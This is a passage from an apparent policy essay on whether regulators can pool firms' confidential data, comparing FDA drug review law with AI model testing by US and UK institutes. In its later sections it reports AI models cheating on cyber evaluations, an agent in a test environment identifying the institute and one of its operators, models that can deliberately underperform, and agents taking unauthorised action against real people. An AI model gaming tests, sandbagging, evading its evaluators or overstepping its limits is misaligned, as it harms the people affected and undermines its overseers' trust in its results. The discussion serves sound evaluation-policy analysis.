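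Rapid hiring lowers average experience too. Pink Sheet's *CDER's Generational Shift* reported that after two years of rapid hiring, 38% of the drug center's employees had been in the job for less than two years. More reviewers mean less work for each, so a growing agency may become less experienced and less rushed at the same time.

Staff cuts increase the workload of those who remain and may also remove experience. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would eliminate about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said that drug reviewers would keep theirs, but reviewers rely on other employees to organise meetings, maintain records and explain how the agency handled similar cases. If the quality of decisions later declined, it would be difficult to tell whether the cause was lost knowledge or heavier workloads.

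### Putting the files in one place

The FDA has begun using software to make its records easier to find. In May 2026 it announced that it had combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data in one platform, called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). It was also connecting HALO to Elsa, an AI tool it had introduced in June 2025. Staff previously had to upload documents to Elsa for each conversation. Once the connection is complete, they should be able to ask Elsa about the agency's own files, analyse data and draw charts. Elsa does not train on companies' submissions, and the agency says its experts check the inputs, the analysis and how staff use the results.

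Being able to search past evaluations could save reviewers a lot of time. According to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, FDA officials told a conference that staff had been spending about half their time gathering the information they needed for reviews. A new reviewer who could search decades of evaluations in minutes might find something like the Zoloft question without knowing a colleague who remembered it.

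Experienced reviewers do more than find old documents. Steven Musser, an FDA official, warned at the same conference that current AI tools do not judge the quality of scientific evidence. A tool's summary might list 100 papers as evidence that a substance is dangerous and three as evidence that it is not, without showing that the three were much better studies. The tools' answers can also change from one query to the next. Merging databases does not make their contents comparable, as the FDA's trouble with the companies' answers about suicidality in 2003 showed.

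It's also unclear how much of the archive each reviewer will be able to search. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* notes that officials describe the data as compartmentalized by center, so the platform may preserve the divisions ElZarrad complains about. Turow, writing for the law firm Skadden, worries instead that staff could accidentally mix competitors' files now that clumsy old systems no longer keep them apart. The law, rather than the software, determines how far reviewers may use one company's secrets when judging another's drug.

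The FDA's announcement gives no measurements of speed, accuracy or safety. Officials reported that AI was 98% accurate at redacting confidential material from documents before release, but accuracy at this clerical task doesn't show whether reviewers make better decisions. Vid Desai, the agency's former chief information officer, estimates that the number of submissions has doubled in 20 years and thinks that their volume and complexity are growing faster than AI's ability to help.

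### A study that could settle it

The obvious study would assign similar applications at random to more and less experienced teams and then wait for safety problems. It would take far too long. Suppose that 32% of drugs have a later safety event, as in Downing's sample, and that experienced teams could reduce this to 24%, which would be an impressive improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of drugs needed in each group is:

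(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.32 × 0.68 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.08² ≈ 490

The FDA approved 222 new drugs in the ten years that Downing studied. At that pace, the trial would last about 44 years.

A quicker method would use old applications whose outcomes are already known. Researchers could prepare shortened safety files for drugs that later proved harmful, choosing only cases where the original data showed some sign of the problem. They would mix these with files for drugs that have stayed safe, remove the names, and give them to reviewers who had not worked on them. The reviewers would say what worried them and what further data they would request. Researchers would need to count false alarms as carefully as correct warnings, because a reviewer who objected to every drug would catch all the harmful ones.

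If new reviewers recognised the danger in 45% of the harmful drugs' files and experienced ones in 60%, each group would need about 170 readings to detect the difference, or somewhat more because each person would read several files. The FDA could organise that within months. The researchers should record how many similar drugs each reviewer had seen, and from how many companies, rather than rely on years of service. They could also let a randomly chosen half of each group search earlier applications through Elsa. If new reviewers with access to the archive did as well as experienced ones, losing the files or restricting access to them would be a bigger risk for the FDA than staff turnover.

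## May a regulator use one firm's secrets to judge another firm's product?

An FDA reviewer may generally use what they learned from one company's confidential file when judging a rival's drug. The reviewer may not reveal the first company's secrets, and normally may not treat its trials as proof that the rival's drug is safe and effective. As the FDA makes its archive easier to search, its staff will see competitors' secrets more often, so these limits will matter more.

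American law treats four acts differently:

- Disclosing a firm's data to the public or to a competitor.
- Relying on a firm's data to approve a competitor's product.
- Using a firm's data to recognise a danger that a competitor's product may share.
- Publishing a pooled result that names no firm.

Congress has written detailed rules about disclosure and reliance, but much less about using data to recognise a shared danger, which is what cross-firm pooling mostly requires.

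### What officials may not reveal

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential statistics without legal authority. An employee convicted under it faces a fine or up to a year in prison, and loses the job. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove the employee knew that official policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure.

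The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*, part of the drug statute, contains a narrower ban on misusing trade-secret methods and processes that officials learn about through the FDA's work. Officials may not use these secrets for their own advantage or reveal them outside the Department of Health and Human Services, except to a court in a relevant case. They may share them with colleagues within the department, so a reviewer of psychiatric drugs can tell a reviewer of epilepsy drugs what a company's file contains.

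Results about side effects usually aren't trade secrets under the FDA's definition. Officer, Meyers and Smyth (2022) explain that the agency reserves the term for commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices used to make a product. Trial results more often count as confidential commercial information, which the FDA also withholds.

Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold both kinds of secret. Agencies once had to show that releasing a company's information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped that test, and information now counts as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and shares it expecting secrecy, according to the think tank IFP. A 2016 law also requires agencies to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold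 it, but in 2022 a federal appeals court accepted harm to the company's commercial interests as sufficient.

Some of this protection can end. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, the FDA must normally release safety and effectiveness data on request if the company has abandoned its application, if the agency has made a final decision to refuse or withdraw approval, or once a generic copy could be approved. Manufacturing details are harder to get. IFP describes researchers who asked for the file on an HIV drug more than 20 years after its development. The FDA gave them 464 pages, including reports of side effects, but removed everything about how the company made the drug.

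### Relying on a rival's trials

Trials are expensive, so a company may want to use a competitor's trials to win approval for its own drug. It can do this if the competitor gives it a right of reference. The Code of Federal Regulations defines that right as the authority to rely on a study to obtain approval, including the ability to let the FDA audit the raw data if necessary.

A company without that permission may be able to file a 505(b)(2) application, named after a section of the drug statute. This kind of application relies on at least some essential studies that others conducted. For a slow-release version of an approved drug, for example, the company might run only the trials needed to show that the new version is safe and works. For the rest, it would rely on published studies or on the FDA's earlier conclusion about the original drug, without seeing the competitor's confidential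 file.

Congress makes these companies wait for a period called data exclusivity. For five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, nobody may submit an application that relies on the drug's trials, though an applicant that also challenges a patent may submit after four. If a company runs essential new trials of a known ingredient, perhaps for a new use, the FDA can't let an application that relies on them for that use take effect for three years. Data exclusivity doesn't stop a rival that has run all its own trials, or prevent the FDA from using the original data to look for dangers in the rival's drug.

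For medical devices, the law is more explicit about what the agency itself may do with old data. Under section 520(h)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, six years after approving an application for a high-risk device, the FDA may use the safety and effectiveness data in it to approve another company's device, change how strictly it regulates a type of device, or set a performance standard. It may not use manufacturing methods, product composition or other trade secrets for these purposes. A 1990 version of the rule allowed this reuse only after the FDA had approved four devices of the same kind.

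### Two companies that went to court

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an agency may use one company's secrets to review another's product in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides and submitted the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress had allowed the EPA to consider such data when a competitor applied to sell a pesticide, and to disclose much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

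The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the government had promised | Is using or disclosing the data a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto receives adequate compensation |
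| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for new ingredients, then compensation from rivals until year 15 | No |

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, the Court did not stop the EPA from using them. Monsanto could only seek payment afterwards.

In one footnote, the Court said that an agency does not violate the Trade Secrets Act by considering one applicant's data when it reviews another's application. In another, it said that if data reveal a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it as a result, the company has not lost a trade secret and can't claim compensation for one.

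Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought companies before 1972 had good reason to expect the EPA to keep their secrets from the public, since the Trade Secrets Act already made disclosure a crime. She found the EPA's internal use of those secrets a harder question and would have sent it back to the lower court. She noted that internal use does less damage than disclosure because it leaves the company's position in foreign markets intact.

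The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same reasoning to the FDA in *Tri-Bio Laboratories, Inc. v. United States of America* (1987). Tri-Bio wanted to sell Gentaject, a copy of a drug for day-old chicks that Schering sold as Garasol. Schering's patent had expired, so Tri-Bio referred the FDA to Schering's tests instead of submitting its own. The FDA refused to consider them because a 1971 regulation barred it from using another company's information without written permission. The court held that this rule had given Schering a property interest in its data. Using the data to approve Gentaject would therefore be a taking, and Congress had provided no way to compensate Schering.

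The outcome was rather absurd, because the FDA's own tests, run while it was defending the lawsuit, had found Gentaject safe and effective, but the court held that the statute did not allow approval based on them. The court also confirmed that the bans on disclosure do not restrict the agency's internal use of information. Congress had already created a route for generic copies of human drugs in 1984, and it did the same for animal drugs in 1988.

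Both disputes were about approving a competitor's product, which lets the competitor benefit from research it didn't pay for. Neither Monsanto nor Schering complained that an agency had used its data to find fault with a competitor. A company would seldom have reason to, since it doesn't pay for the competitor's extra tests. The competitor is more likely to sue, on the grounds that the agency is judging its product on evidence the competitor cannot see.

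### A liver danger in a secret file

Suppose company A stops developing a drug after it causes severe liver damage in several patients, and the results remain confidential. Company B is testing a drug that works the same way, and the reviewer who read A's file is now assessing B's.

The reviewer may ask B for any data relevant to liver safety, such as blood tests for every patient, details of each abnormal result and the reasons patients dropped out. The reviewer can ask for all of this without mentioning A. If B answers that none of its patients has had a serious liver injury, the reviewer can reply that B's trials are too small to rule out a rare injury.

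The reviewer may not tell B that A's drug damaged patients' livers, or even that A was testing such a drug if this isn't public. A general remark that drugs of this type may harm the liver is safe if published research supports it. Otherwise, the risk of disclosing A's secrets depends largely on how easily B could guess the source. The U.S. Code forbids officials to make secrets known "in any manner or to any extent" without authority, so even a hint might break the law if A is B's only competitor. An unusual question can also be a hint. The FDA can reduce this risk by asking every company with a similar drug the same questions, which would also produce more comparable data.

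Under the U.S. Code's rules on new drugs, the FDA can halt a trial that exposes volunteers to an unreasonable risk, and it can refuse approval if B has not tested the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods. In 2007, Congress also gave the FDA the power to order a study after approval because of what it knows about a related drug.

But using these powers may expose A's secret. When the FDA halts a trial, it has to specify the information behind its decision. If it proposes to refuse approval, B can demand a hearing and later appeal to a court. If A's file is the only evidence, the FDA may have to choose between protecting the secret and defending its decision. B could also argue that A's file is irrelevant, because the statute lets the FDA weigh other information "with respect to such drug" and A's is a different drug. The FDA could defend its decision more easily if it used A's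 file only to decide what to ask B, then based the decision on B's own results.

Reviewers have less freedom to help B than to make demands of it. Suppose A's file also shows that half the dose works just as well and doesn't harm the liver. Telling B to halve its dose could reveal the most valuable result of A's research. Yet B's volunteers may be taking a drug the government has reason to think is dangerous, and B can't warn them about a risk it doesn't know about. The FDA can protect them by halting the trial or requiring frequent blood tests, but it can't simply give B the evidence.

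### Publishing a total that names nobody

The FDA might instead warn every company by publishing a pooled result without naming the drugs. Its analyses of antidepressants and epilepsy drugs did name them, but those drugs were already on sale. For products still in development, an anonymous pooled result may be the most it can publish.

Even a total can reveal a secret if few companies contributed to it. If a regulator discloses that two companies' trials included ten liver injuries between them, the company that had three knows its rival had seven.

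A similar problem led to a lawsuit over antimicrobial drugs for animals. The Government Accountability Project sought 2009 sales totals for each class of drug, broken down by how farmers and vets give them (*Plaintiff's Reply in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2014). The FDA argued that it had properly removed sales data that companies had submitted under a 2008 law (*Defendant's Reply in Support of Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2013). That law requires the FDA to publish annual totals, but not separately for any class with fewer than three companies.

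When a combined figure covers at least three companies, none of them can calculate any one rival's figure, but each can still learn something about its rivals as a group. Suppose three AI developers' models fail a safety test 20% of the time on average. A developer that knows its own model failed 5% of the time can work out that the other two averaged 27.5%. AI testing institutes will often have this problem because there are so few frontier developers.

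### The rejection letters

In 2025 the FDA began publishing large batches of its rejection letters, called complete response letters. In July it released more than 200, all for products it had since approved, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*. On 4 September it released another 89, generally for pending or withdrawn applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025). It also promised to publish new letters promptly, after removing trade secrets and other confidential information.

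Publishing rejection letters helps only when a firm has applied for approval. If the FDA had rejected A's drug because of liver damage and published the letter, the reviewer could discuss it openly with B, and B could warn its volunteers. But A gave up before applying, so there would be no letter. Many of the most dangerous drugs probably never get as far as an application.

The main legal objection to the FDA's release of complete response letters is that it broke the agency's own rules. Under its regulations, the FDA may not disclose that an application exists before it sends an approval letter, as Arnold & Porter points out. According to CSPI, the agency had previously said it would need to change its regulations before releasing the letters. The drug statute provides for releasing data once the FDA has issued a final refusal, but a complete response letter isn't final, because the company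 can fix the problems and try again. Arnold & Porter also found that the FDA had removed confidential details inconsistently and left some in.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed company. It argued that the FDA's rejection letters give competitors a "roadmap" for avoiding the company's mistakes, and that the agency's advice is inseparable from the confidential data it concerns. The company wants notice before the FDA publishes a letter and ten days to contest it, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reported that month that the industry had not yet begun a wave of lawsuits.

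The blogger learninghealthadam replies that the letters are useful because they show the FDA's reasoning, which shouldn't belong to any company. He adds that the "trial and error" that competitors could avoid often consists of experiments on human volunteers. These are good reasons to publish the letters, but they don't address the objection about the regulation. The FDA could resolve that objection by rewriting the regulation, which would also make it harder for a later commissioner to quietly drop the policy.

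### What governments have promised AI developers

In some ways, the law makes pooling easier for AI testing institutes than for the FDA. The institutes don't approve models, so no developer can use a rival's test results to get its own model approved, and there is no need for data exclusivity. Much of what the institutes know also comes from their own work. If a tester invents a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards, trying it on another developer's model need not reveal anyone's secrets. This would be less clear if the tester had needed confidential details of the first developer's filters to invent the prompt.

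The Trade Secrets Act applies to American testers because they are federal employees. They can't pass one developer's secrets to another, but by the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Monsanto case, the Act doesn't stop them from using what they learned from one model when they test another. An agreement with a developer might restrict that use. Companies that want to sell drugs have to accept the terms Congress set for the FDA, but an institute that depends on voluntary access has to negotiate, and a developer might insist that the institute use confidential information only to test that developer's own models.

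Little is public about what the American institute has agreed to. NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and further ones in May 2026, but neither NIST nor the developers appear to have published the texts. The announcements describe early access, joint research and feedback to developers. They leave several questions about confidentiality open:

- May testers use confidential details of one developer's safeguards when they attack another's?
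- May the institute tell a developer how its model compares with unnamed rivals?
- How long may the institute keep its results for comparison with later models?
- Can a developer delay or block publication?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), outlines another arrangement. Developers may volunteer models with advanced cyber capabilities to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't specify them. Restrictions on use could matter most for pooling, because they might prevent officials from applying what they learned from one model to another, even if the officials disclosed nothing.

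Officials had 60 days to design the arrangement with developers. In June, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) listed the legal and confidentiality protections for early access among the open questions, and Ropes & Gray (2026) advised developers to study the terms carefully before joining. Officials can share assessments with developers as appropriate, but because the cyber benchmarks are classified, they may have trouble explaining a shared weakness to engineers who lack security clearance.

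Journalists and competitors could also request test results under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 should protect secrets that a developer supplies, but it covers only information "obtained from a person", so a score from the government's own test may not qualify. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between government laboratories and companies, federal law lets the laboratory keep results confidential for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from the company. It isn't clear from the announcements whether NIST's testing agreements take this form. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a company gives in confidence, and commercially sensitive information unless the public interest favours release.

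Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. But they may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

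The deletion rule could make pooling difficult. If the Commission requests data only to assess one developer's model, it might have to delete the data before a rival's model arrives for comparison, whereas it could keep data requested to monitor risks across the whole market much longer. In 2003 FDA staff could reread several companies' antidepressant trials because the agency still had the files. The Commission could keep that ability by telling developers, when it requests their data, that it intends to compare the data with data from later models.

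## What do drug regulators and AI testers receive, and can it be compared?

Permission to reuse firms' data is of little use if the data can't be compared. The FDA receives results that sponsors produce, in a format the agency requires. AI testing institutes mostly receive a model and produce their own results, which should make comparison easier, but they have much less control over which models they receive, when, and in what condition.

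### What a drug application contains

A company may not ship a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application for it. Federal regulations list what the application must contain, including:

- Data on each patient in the main trials, and safety data from the others.
- The complete case report forms, on which trial staff record a patient's progress, for everyone who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect.
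- An integrated summary of safety, in which the sponsor analyses the safety evidence from all its trials together.
- Any other relevant information the sponsor has, from any source, including failed trials and sales abroad.

Patient-level data let the FDA apply one definition of a harm to every company's trials, as it eventually did with antidepressants. Each sponsor has already pooled its own trials in the integrated summary, so the FDA only has to pool across companies. In the earlier example of 24 trials from eight companies, doing so raised the chance of detecting a shared harm from about 30% to 98%. Sponsors must also submit other relevant information, so they can't lawfully leave out a trial that went badly.

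Sponsors have had to file these applications as an electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD) since May 2017. The format has five modules, covering administrative forms, summaries, manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. Regulators in Europe and Japan use the same basic structure. A single application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, but a reviewer who wants to compare two companies' safety summaries knows where to find both.

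For studies that began after 17 December 2016, the FDA also requires data to follow the standards of the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit. One table lists the patients, another their side effects, and another their laboratory results, and the columns have the same names in every company's files. A program that counts liver injuries in one company's trials should therefore run on another company's with few changes.

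The side-effects table has one column for the trial doctor's words and another for the matching term in a standard medical dictionary. A reviewer with such a table in 2002 could have searched the doctors' words for the suicide attempts that GSK had filed under "emotional lability".

A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded, such as whether the child with the pencil meant to hurt himself. Older trials need converting to the format before anyone can pool them with new ones. The diabetes companies' heart trials had different designs, so even a perfect common format would not have made them comparable.

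The FDA can enforce these requirements because companies can't sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. It can refuse within 60 days to review an incomplete application, and it can reject data in the wrong format. A sponsor with bad results may abandon the drug, but it can't sell the drug without submitting those results to the FDA.

### Five American developers agree to testing

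In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the tests.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. The two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST said it had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

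The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government can take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. This helps pooling because an expert on nuclear or biological weapons can examine five companies' models without working for the institute. But all five companies joined by choice, and the announcements mention no penalty for leaving.

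### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, created a second government route for testing AI models. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gives NIST only a consulting role. The three lead agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it.

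The early access period of up to 30 days applies to these covered models. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the Federal Register text, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

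Pooling is easier when every covered model takes the same government tests, because the results can be compared across firms. The FDA rarely has a common test like this, since rival sponsors design their own trials. But the government tests cover only cyber capabilities, and few people can check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard independently, since they don't depend on developers for money.

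The order may also split the government's knowledge between agencies. The NSA could hold the best results on hacking while CAISSI holds those on biology and chemistry, and a reviewer at either agency might miss a pattern that runs across both sets of results. The order doesn't require the NSA to share its results with CAISSI, although the two can consult each other.

Officials finalised the framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Axios reported that the White House had no plan to release it (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New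 De Facto AI*, 2026).

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review applies only to closed models, which their developers control. This limit is strange because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter after a bad test result, but can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, even though anyone can test them afterwards.

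The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also criticizes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Events in June give this some support. The administration placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then pulled its newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* for CNN. The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

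Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by this order, because he cited no statute that would allow one. Both views can be right, because a developer that has just watched a rival withdraw its best models will probably cooperate even if the order lets it refuse. That cooperation may give American testers good coverage for now. But officials can press one company harder than another, or stop pressing at all, whereas the drug statute applies to every sponsor until Congress changes it.

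### Britain loses access to a model

Britain's access also depends on agreements with individual companies. AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards. AISI also works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The British and American institutes once pooled their access to models under an April 2024 agreement to test them together. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

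In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to some American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.

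The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, an official told Politico. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) places the request amid wider concern about the cyber risks of capable models. There is some sense in limiting who holds a model that can find unknown flaws in government networks, because it might leak from any organisation that has it. But the request also meant Britain would have less time to find weaknesses in the models and in its own networks.

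The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows this sharing but doesn't require it.

Even a short gap can distort a pooled record. Officials are most likely to hold back the models that worry them most, so the missing results won't be a random sample. If AISI misses the strongest model of each generation, its trend lines will make progress look slower than it is.

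### What testers get and what stays with the developer

A model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still be able to do so. To measure that ability, testers need a version without the usual safeguards, which NIST says developers frequently supply. AISI had such versions for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are switched on.

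However, there is no single standard procedure for removing safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), from a private biosecurity group, describes several variants of one model. One lacked the outer filters that check requests and answers about biology, but could still refuse requests by itself. Another had neither the filters nor the trained refusals, and others had every safeguard that the public version would have. Suppose one developer supplies a model with all safeguards removed, and a rival supplies one that has no filters but still refuses a third of the questions. If testers count refusals as failures, the rival's model will look less capable, even though it might have been able to answer the questions it refused.

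The institutes seldom get background information about a model. In announcing the May agreements, NIST promised information-sharing in general terms but didn't mention training data, developers' internal test results or incident logs. The Congressional Research Service thinks companies that join the new framework may face more probing questions about their training data and their own red-teaming results, which suggests officials have not routinely had this information. There are exceptions. In July 2026, AISI described tests of the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

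Without the training data, a tester can't be sure whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer before. Private questions reduce this risk, though a developer may still have trained its model on very similar ones. Without the developer's internal results, the institute can't learn from tests it didn't think to run. The equivalents in a drug application are the failed trials and unexpected findings that the sponsor has to submit. Without incident logs, the institute can't compare what goes wrong when people use the models. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing information about incidents as an area for future work.

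There are also good reasons to be cautious about giving testers more. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers. Stolen patient records would be a terrible breach of privacy, but they would not give attackers a tool for attacking a hospital.

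### Why two scores may not be comparable

A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same during the FDA's review, and a sponsor that changes the tablet has to show that the trial results still apply. AI models often change while testers are working on them. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. The early version, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one comparable to the early version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

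This is a success for testing, since the developer fixed a weakness before launch. It also shows that results reported under the same name, GPT-6.2 Astra, may not be comparable. A tester who stopped on 30 October would have recorded that the model almost never refused, while one who began on 6 November would have recorded that it always did. A third tester who had only the versions with full safeguards would have noticed no change, because those versions refused throughout.

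Test results can depend as much on the testers' effort as on the model. Scaffolding raised average success on a public software test by almost 40% in late 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the newest models with minimal scaffolding had historically done worse than the previous generation's best agents. A tester who used a simple scaffold on this year's model and an excellent one on last year's could therefore conclude that AI had got worse. More recent results suggest that the gap may be closing, though AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolds matter less or because the test had become too easy.

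This kind of error is much larger than chance variation. If a model succeeds on half of AISI's usual ten runs, the standard error for one task is √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. The standard error of the average over 50 such tasks is 16/√50, or about 2.2 points, and that of the difference between two models is about 3.2 points. If a better scaffold raises a 50% success rate by 40%, the new rate is 70%, a gain of 20 points. More runs per task would reduce the standard error but not the gain from the scaffold.

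Computing budgets create a similar problem. Suppose model A solves a hacking task on 12% of attempts and model B on 8%. If each gets one attempt, A looks better. But if B gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, its chance rises to 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but an attacker can try more than once. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast frontier models seem to improve. In separate work with the company Irregular, it found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do on cyber tasks.

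It isn't obvious what budget would make a comparison between models fair. Giving each model the same number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) favours models that reason briefly. Spending the same amount of money on each favours cheap models, at least until their developers change the prices. A tester worried about misuse may want to know the most each model can do at any budget. I would want scores at several budgets, because the model that scores higher at a small budget may score lower at a large one.

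Models can also interfere with their own tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may outscore one that attempts the real task, so testers have to read what the models did as well as count the successes. In another experiment, an AI agent in an isolated test environment on AISI's research platform identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite initial countermeasures. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it. AISI's 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

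AI testers could borrow a method from the heart-safety studies described earlier, in which volunteers also take an older drug with a known effect. If the study fails to detect that effect, researchers don't trust its result for the new drug. Similarly, an AI institute could rerun the same older model whenever it tests a new one. If the older model's score changed by 15 points, the staff would know that their tools or budget had affected the result. An open-weight model would be best for this, because no developer can alter it or switch it off.

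### Measuring uplift in the same way

Studies of uplift, the help that a model gives people with a harmful task, are even harder to compare than scores. They depend on who takes part, how long they have, what help the comparison group gets and how the researchers judge success. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft about best practices for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), numbered SP 2400-801. ("SI" is the administration's replacement for "AI".)

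AISI's virus-recovery study, which found an odds ratio of 4.7, shows why an agreed method would help. If 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, that ratio means about 20% succeed with the model. If 30% succeed with the internet alone, it means about 67% succeed with the model. The same odds ratio can therefore describe a gain of 15 percentage points or 37, depending on how skilled the participants were and how hard the task was.

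Differences between comparison groups also make results hard to compare. Many search engines now answer questions with AI, so people using "the internet alone" get more help than they did a few years ago. A new model could show less uplift than an old one simply because its comparison group had better tools. To be comparable, two studies of rival models would need participants with similar backgrounds, the same task, the same time limit and the same rules about search engines. The rival companies' asthma trials had this kind of consistency.

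### What the law makes AI developers file

The European Union comes closest to requiring a file on each AI model. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a description of the model's design, training process and data, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it itself.

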